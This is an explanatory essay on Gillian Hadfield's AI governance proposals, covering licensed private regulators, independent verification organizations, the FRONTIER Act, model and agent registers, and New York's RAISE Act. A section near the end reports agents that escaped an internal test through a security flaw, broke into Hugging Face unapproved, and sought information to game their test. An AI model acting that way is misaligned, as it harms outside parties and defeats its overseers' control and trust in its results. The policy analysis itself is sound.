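Hadfield mainly compares licensed private regulators to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US securities brokers. FINRA writes rules for its member firms, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve. It can fine, suspend or expel members, and expulsion shuts a firm out of the market. FINRA takes action when a broker breaks its rule on supervising staff, while the SEC handles violations of securities law.

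FINRA shows that a private body supervised by the government can hold real power over an industry. It is weaker evidence that a market of competing private regulators would work, because FINRA has no competitors and the SEC doesn't judge it by outcomes. Hadfield acknowledges both differences. She also cites a criticism that FINRA has come to behave like a government agency and lost the advantages of a private regulator. The 1938 law behind the arrangement allowed more than one such body, but brokers ended up with a single regulator.

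### Would companies choose the most lenient regulator?

A company that selects and pays its regulator has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies are the usual cautionary example. Bond issuers paid the agencies for ratings, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed.

Hadfield and Clark reply that the agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes. In a regulatory market, the licence sets a minimum standard, so providers should compete on cost rather than leniency. A provider that goes easy on its customers to win business risks losing all of them at once.

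The legal think tank LawAI objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that when developers choose and pay their certifiers, the certifiers' financial interests can conflict with high standards. LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the risk.

Hadfield's reply depends on government catching a lax provider before anyone gets hurt, which can fail, as her own second example shows. The US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and government inspectors repeatedly reported that oversight was inadequate before two 737 MAX airliners crashed. Hadfield and Clark conclude that oversight needs steady funding, and they concede that their model cannot supply the political will to regulate.

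### Can government measure the outcome?

Hadfield argues that government can judge a private regulator's results without knowing the best way to achieve them. This is convincing for self-driving cars, because accidents are common enough to count. But years may pass without a bioweapons attack even if the private regulator is careless, so government would have to judge the regulator's methods. That takes much of the expertise that, on Hadfield's argument, government lacks.

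She accepts that government will need technical staff, though perhaps fewer or of a different kind. She notes that it can make sharing data a condition of providers' licences. Government could also attack approved models itself to find what a provider missed. Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar test for drone software.

### Are there enough companies, and would capture be any less likely?

A competitive market needs several regulators, each with several customers. Hadfield and Clark admit that two or three developers could not sustain such a market. They suggest limiting each regulator's market share, making it easy for developers to switch regulators, and licensing regulators across borders to enlarge the market. None of these measures increases the number of frontier developers. A small market also weakens the main threat against regulators, losing their licence, because the government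 will hesitate to revoke a licence if no other regulator can take over the work.

Regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, already affects public agencies through lobbying, campaign money and staff who move between government and industry. Hadfield thinks private regulators are probably no more likely to be captured, and may be less so, because they would have their own income and expertise and a reason to report rivals that cheat. She and Clark add that government could watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That advantage applies to AI used in hiring or banking, but not to frontier AI, where there may be as many regulators as developers.

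### Paying regulators to be careful

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory to ask what would make private regulators invest in good tests. In their model, a regulator chooses to be high-quality, which lowers its profit by 1 unit, or low-quality, which means it detects nothing. AI companies see this choice, then decide whether to develop safely or cut corners to get to market sooner. The interesting cases are those where companies gain from cutting corners but society would prefer that they didn't.

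The researchers compared two ways for government to pay regulators. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but government takes it back if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour.

Suppose the payment is 1.2 and companies behave safely only when a high-quality regulator is watching. Under the bounty, a high-quality regulator has no unsafe companies to catch and gets −1, while a low-quality one gets 0. Regulators therefore stop investing in quality, and companies go back to behaving unsafely. With the vigilant payment, the high-quality regulator gets 0.2 and the low-quality one, which misses the unsafe companies, gets 0, so regulators do slightly better by investing in quality.

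Vigilant payments don't remove the problem entirely. If companies become safe regardless of which regulator oversees them, a low-quality regulator keeps the full 1.2, so standards slip and unsafe behaviour can return. In the model, direct government regulation did better on safety but slowed companies down where society would have preferred to accept the risk. That comparison assumed government could detect unsafe behaviour as well as the best private regulators, which Hadfield would dispute.

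The study supports the part of her design in which a regulator loses something when it misses a danger. It doesn't test the objection about lenient regulators, because the model assigns companies to regulators instead of letting them choose. Bova and colleagues expect that companies in an open market would pay more for a favourable evaluation. The model also has 50 companies and 50 regulators, far more than the frontier is likely to have. Somebody still has to discover what the regulators missed, so government needs to monitor AI companies independently.

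### From regulatory markets to IVOs

US lawmakers have taken up the idea under the name "independent verification organization" (IVO), meaning an expert body that government approves to check whether AI systems meet safety outcomes. Hadfield devised the core of the design, in which government sets goals and licenses competing private bodies to pursue them, and she developed the AI version with Clark. The policy writer Dean Ball built on it in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he names their paper as one of its largest sources of inspiration. According to LawAI, the non-profit Fathom then turned Ball's version into model legislation.

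Fathom's version is voluntary, whereas Hadfield and Clark would require companies to take part. Under Fathom's system, companies would seek certification as a "gold standard" seal and in return get legal benefits, such as a presumption in court that they complied with their duties. Hadfield has promoted this version too, appearing with Fathom's Andrew Freedman on *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast* to discuss a California bill based on it. She has been a senior adviser to Fathom since 2025, according to her CV.

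| Measure | Who must use a private verifier? | Does government approve verifiers? | What does a company get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's proposal | Every company in the regulated field | Yes, and can revoke the licence | Good standing with government |
| California SB 813 (failed in 2026) | Nobody | Yes | A shield from some lawsuits |
| Virginia (April 2026) | Nobody; the state will study IVOs | Not yet | Nothing yet |
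| Connecticut (May 2026) | Nobody | Yes, up to five | Help in court |
| FRONTIER Act (pending bill) | The largest frontier developers | Yes, and can revoke the licence | Compliance with a federal duty |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies, by their own promise | No | No legal protection |

California's SB 813 shows the risk of rewarding developers who volunteer for certification. It would have protected certified developers from tort claims, such as lawsuits over injuries caused by carelessness. If a verifier approved a dangerous system, its victims might have had no remedy against the developer. Connecticut's pilot is more cautious. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and their certification counts in a company's favour in court but doesn't block the lawsuit. The pilot keeps approved private verifiers and leaves room for competition,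 but it drops the obligation to use one, so the companies that most need checking can stay away.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill is much closer to the original. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with two other Republicans and three Democrats as co-sponsors. They took it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. As of 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action since the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

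The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require "very large" developers to retain a licensed IVO. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The IVO would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

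Licence applicants would submit their own tests and metrics, and a new Commerce official, advised by expert panels, would decide whether they were adequate. The official would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The revocation rule resembles the vigilant payment in *Both eyes open*, since the verifier loses when it misses something. The bill also provides for a yearly government report on whether the IVO market is competitive and independent.

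The bill departs from Hadfield's design in two ways. Her private regulators could impose requirements and collect fines. An IVO recommends corrections, and the fines in that part of the bill are for failures such as withholding access or reports, not for rejecting its advice. The required outcome is also vaguer than her bioweapon limit, since a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Hadfield wants public bodies to make judgments like weighing benefits against possible deaths, but under the bill the IVO would make much of that judgment, subject to the Commerce official's approval.

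The bill shields IVOs, but not developers, from lawsuits. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This protection might persuade firms to enter a risky business. But Hadfield and Clark blamed the failure of the credit-rating agencies partly on the same lack of liability, and the bill leaves government oversight, the other factor they identified, as the only check on IVOs.

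The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. Sponsors quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte want a single national standard. But if the Commerce Department licensed weak verifiers, states could not require better ones. State attorneys general could still request the reports and sue developers for violations, and states would keep their general laws and their laws protecting children.

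OpenAI has endorsed the bill's independent audits, CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company would probably have to hire an IVO but would also escape some state rules, so its support doesn't show that the audits would be strict. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late unless companies keep records as events happen and verification is truly independent.

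### Auditors without licences

Six companies may have outside auditors before Congress acts. In September 2026 they signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist. Like Hadfield's design, the accord relies on outside checks, but the government does not license the auditors and so cannot revoke the licence of one that misses a danger.

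## What has she proposed for frontier models, AI agents and extreme risks?

To oversee AI companies, a public agency or licensed private regulator first needs to know which models exist and who built them. Hadfield has proposed a register of frontier models, so that government knows what developers are building, and a register of AI agents, so that people harmed by an agent know whom to sue. In November 2026 New York began registering the largest frontier developers, but its law lacks the part of her plan that could quickly stop the use of a dangerous model.

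### A register of models that only government can read

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed the model register in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, then headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publisher. The three complained that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them, and that even the companies could only guess what their rivals were building.

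Under the proposal, the developer of a model above a set threshold would have to describe its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Hadfield later added to this list the safety tests the developer has run and the risks it knows about. The developer would keep the model and the data, and would not have to pass any test or meet any standard. Developers that left things out or lied would face penalties, including removal from the register. In the United States, the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security department could run the register, and existing export-control law might let the government start without a new statute.

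The disclosures would be confidential, much as tax returns are. The EU's draft AI Act would have put details of such models in a public database, but Hadfield and colleagues wanted to protect trade secrets and leave public transparency to other laws. Officials who read every developer's filing would see the whole field, which no single company can do, and could build the expertise for a future regulator. But confidentiality would also prevent independent researchers from checking the filings or seeing whether officials had ignored a warning in them.

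The register would rely mostly on buyers for enforcement. A company buying a model's services would have to check the model's registration or face a penalty, just as employers must check that a new hire may work in the country and banks must check that a business is registered before opening an account for it. An unregistered developer would lose its customers, even if it were abroad and beyond a regulator's reach.

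The same duty would give officials a way to shut off a model by suspending its registration, after which no business could lawfully buy its services. They might do this if, for example, one developer told the registry that its new model had a dangerous capability that other developers had not yet tested for. Hadfield suggests that customers' software might check the registration every time it calls the model, so a suspension could take effect almost at once. It would also cut off every hospital or bank that relied on the model. She leaves open how much evidence officials would need and how a developer could appeal.

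McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, expanded the plan in *AI Model Registries* (2024), written with Cuéllar and O'Reilly. They propose a central database of commercial and safety information that developers would have to supply before releasing a model to the public.

### Where a model register would struggle

The first difficulty is where to set the threshold for registration. In 2023 Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly suggested setting it slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4. Hadfield says this was meant to mark the limit of what government knew about models, not the point where they become dangerous, and that the threshold would have to move. But if officials raise it with each generation, a new model could enter the market unregistered even though it is as capable as one that previously required registration. Hadfield accepts that smaller models may turn out to need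 regulation, and regards the register as a base to which legislators could add.

Registration is harder to check for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so a business with enough computing power can run its own copy. There is then no sale at which a supplier could check the registration. Hadfield says that whether the business should have to check it depends on the risks. When she wrote, she thought open-weight models fell outside the definition of a frontier model because they were considerably smaller than GPT-4. The best ones have since overtaken GPT-4 in ability, so the question now matters. A suspension would stop law-abiding companies from using their copies, but others could keep running theirs.

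This also weakens one of the original arguments for the register. Hadfield and colleagues expected it to separate scrupulous developers from those with something to hide, whom the police could then investigate. That works when a developer sells its model, because customers will ask for proof of registration, but a group that trains or downloads a model for its own use has no customers.

The register also might not cover a developer's use of its own model before release. McKernon and colleagues tie the duty to report to public deployment, but a company can use a new model for its own research long before releasing it.

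The registry would hold descriptions of how every leading developer trains its models, making it an attractive target for spies and competitors. The 2023 proposal calls for high security but does not specify how to achieve it.

### What New York registers

When Hadfield wrote her later account, China required registration for algorithms and chatbots, but the United States had no registration requirement specifically for AI. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, introduces such a requirement. A new state office, DIGIT, opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

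The Act requires developers to register themselves, not their models. This duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives the text of the registration clause.

| | The 2023 proposal | New York's RAISE Act |
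|---|---|---|
| What goes on the register | Each frontier model | Each large frontier developer |
| What the developer files | The model's size, training methods, data and capabilities | Company names, addresses, major owners and contacts |
| What the public sees | Nothing from the filing, unless government releases it | A list of the developers that have filed |
| Must buyers check? | Yes | No |
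| What follows if a developer doesn't register | Nobody may lawfully use the model | A penalty of $1,000 a day, and possibly others |

Developers must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the information or a model's ownership changes. The clause also lets the office decide what else the filing must contain, so the office may later be able to ask about individual models.

The state learns about models through other parts of the law. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must publish a report on each new frontier model, with its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This internal-use requirement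 goes further than the 2023 proposal. But the reports need not include a model's size, training methods or data sources, the details Hadfield most wants officials to see.

The Act doesn't require buyers to check anything. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The penalty clause is worded more loosely than the duty. It covers "any person" who "operates" a frontier model without a current filing, and the Act doesn't define "operates". Even on a broad reading, a cautious customer would only have to check that the developer's name is on a public list, and could learn nothing about the model from doing so.

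Without a duty on buyers there is no off-switch, and the daily penalty is too small to replace one. A developer that failed to file for a year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The attorney general could perhaps also seek up to $1 million by arguing that the missing filing is a document the law requires, but a large developer could afford both penalties.

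In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. Their argument would support New York's choice to register companies. Covering developers avoids some of the problems with thresholds, because a company stays covered however small or efficient its next model is. But a buyer cannot learn from a register of companies that one of a company's ten models is unsafe. Regulators could use both designs, with company filings for general oversight and a model register for suspending individual models.

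A bill introduced in October 2026 would bring New York closer to an off-switch by letting the attorney general ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in the state and letting DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would also require assessments by state-licensed examiners. It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion over three years developing frontier models, even if they have not released a product. Getting a court order would probably take longer than suspending a registration, but a judge would hear the developer's side.

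### Why someone might be unable to sue

The register of AI agents solves a different problem, that of identifying whom to sue. A lawsuit needs a defendant with a legal identity and an address where papers can be served. The state keeps this information on file for companies, so a customer with a complaint doesn't have to track down the shareholders. An AI agent that makes contracts under a shop's name may have no such record.

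Hadfield bases her argument on a test that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed in 2023. An agent passes if it can turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It would have to research products, sign supply contracts, arrange shipping and insurance, set prices and perhaps hire people.

In a hypothetical order from such a business, the agent buys 2,000 kettles from a supplier at $15 each and promises to pay the $30,000 within thirty days. It sells the kettles, spends the proceeds on advertising and never pays. The supplier has an ordinary claim under contract law but doesn't know whom to bring it against, because it has only an email address and the name of a website.

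Hadfield sees two ways to fix this, and both need a register.

### Tracing the agent to a person or company

Under the first route, the law makes someone responsible for everything an agent does, and the register links each agent to that person or company. The supplier looks up the agent, finds the user's name and address, and sues her for $30,000. If the law imposes strict liability, the supplier does not have to prove she was at fault, so she cannot defend herself by saying she only told the agent to make money.

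A legislature could instead make the developer of the underlying model liable. The supplier could then sue a company that could certainly pay, but the developer would be responsible for the business decisions of millions of users. It would probably raise prices or limit what agents may buy.

This route gives people who deploy agents a strong reason to supervise them. But it becomes harsher as agents grow more independent, because users will more often have to pay for decisions they could not have foreseen.

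### Letting people sue the agent itself

The second route is legal personhood, which here means the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. It does not imply that the agent is conscious or has human rights. Roman law recognised towns and voluntary organisations as persons in this sense, and modern law does the same for companies.

The supplier would now sue the agent itself, and the register would record what the agent owns. If the agent has only $12,000 and no insurance, the supplier recovers $12,000 and loses $18,000. Hadfield says agents with legal personhood would need to hold assets or insurance for this reason. With insurance covering at least $18,000, the supplier would recover the full amount.

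She thinks there is a reasonable chance that the law will develop this way, for the same reasons it did for companies. Tracing every deal to the individuals behind a business is expensive, and holding one person liable for another's unforeseeable acts can be unreasonable.

The comparison with companies also shows how people could abuse the system. Someone could set up ten agents with $3,000 each, let them run up debts, and lose only the $30,000. The threat of a lawsuit also won't deter an agent unless its designers build it to respond to that threat, so the threat has to reach whoever put up the money. Hadfield suggests that the law could regulate the relationship between an agent and its user or developer, as company law regulates directors, but she does not work out the rules.

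Her other safeguard is to revoke an agent's registration. If everyone who deals with an agent must check that it is registered, an agent that breaks the law, or whose training did not meet the required standard, can be shut out of the market, and its owner loses whatever it was worth. To stop the owner from registering a replacement, the register would have to record the person or company behind each agent, even when the agent itself is the defendant.

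### Identification and the wider economy

An entry in a register of agents is useful only if people can connect it to what an agent did. If an agent orders a kettle, the order would have to carry the agent's identifier, and other agents must not be able to copy that identifier. In *We Need Better Infrastructure to Govern AI Agents*, Hadfield calls for shared technical standards, such as an "Agent ID", that would make agents accountable to the legal and financial systems. She also co-wrote *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which addresses the technical question, with Alan Chan, Seth Lazar and others.

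Private companies could issue such identifiers, and some are exploring the idea. Hadfield objects that a private scheme binds only its members and the parties to a transaction. A neighbour whose flat catches fire because of one of the kettles has never agreed to any website's terms. A public register would serve both her and the supplier.

Hadfield asks whether software that sets prices and rents could make large-scale collusion possible, and whether handing financial transactions to AI could destabilise markets. She expects AI to change how firms and public bodies make economic decisions, a subject she takes up with the economist Andrew Koh in *An Economy of AI Agents*. A competition authority could use a register of agents to find out who runs each pricing agent, but it would still have to decide what to do if the agents had learned to keep prices high without ever agreeing to.

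### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-2025 the problem was still mostly hypothetical. Agents such as OpenAI's Operator needed what Hadfield called "constant babysitting" and could not buy groceries until the user typed in a name and card number. She said it was an open question whether truly independent agents would become feasible.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an attack by an autonomous agent system, as CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026) recounts. Five days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed that the agents were OpenAI's. According to Vorys' *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Agent Escape and Attempted Intrusion of Hugging Face* (2026), they had escaped from an internal test through a previously unknown security weakness and searched for information that would help them do better on the test. The Foundation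 for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) reports that no human knew of the attack or approved it, and that the models ran on OpenAI's own computers throughout.

The incident showed that agents can now carry out long, complicated actions against an outside company without anybody directing them, which largely settles the question of feasibility. It also supports Hadfield's concern about attribution, since the public did not learn whose agents they were until OpenAI said so.

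It is weaker evidence that registration would have helped. Registration is better suited to agents that do business, because a supplier can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but that refusal does not stop an agent from breaking in. An identifier would have revealed the source only if the agents' traffic had carried it, and agents capable of breaking out of a test environment might also be able to remove it.

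The incident supports strict liability more than legal personhood for agents. OpenAI had built the agents and was running them, so under strict liability it would have been the obvious defendant, and it had the money to pay. Legal personhood would have helped nobody, because the agents owned nothing.

New York's law might not have required a report either, because it defines a critical safety incident mainly by deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. The closest other criterion covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is arguable whether exploiting a software flaw is deceptive. The state would have been more likely to learn of the danger from the quarterly summaries on internal use, if OpenAI had assessed the risk beforehand.

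### Is AI a normal technology?

Hadfield also signed a broader warning about AI, *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a *Science* article led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. She later cited it when discussing dangers such as cyberattacks, concentrated power and the displacement of human agency. Because the article was written jointly, it is unclear which parts came from her.

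The opposing view is that AI is a "normal technology", a phrase from an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and that existing law can handle it. Hadfield's work lends this view some support, because the 2023 registry proposal acknowledges that existing laws already prohibit many of the worst things people could do with AI. Even the Hugging Face attack has a precedent, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), which compares it to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that went wrong and prompted institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks.

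Hadfield replies that normal legal methods depend on conditions that AI does not meet. Regulators can usually watch a product's particular uses, but people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Engineers can trace an autopilot failure to code that a person wrote, but nobody can yet do the same for a large neural network. She cites the finding that a model trained on insecure code also began advising users to have their spouses killed. Company secrecy, also one of her reasons for wanting private regulators, makes the models even harder for outsiders to study.

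She adds that governments cannot settle the matter by asking experts. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, believe AI threatens humanity's existence, while LeCun dismisses the idea. A register would give officials their own evidence without requiring them to choose a side first.

Hadfield's most persuasive argument for the model register is that governments already register cars, pesticides and medical devices. These are all normal technologies, so Narayanan and Kapoor's readers could accept a register of models without changing their minds about AI. Legal personhood for agents is a much larger step, and the case for it depends on her prediction that agents will become too independent for anyone to be held responsible for them.
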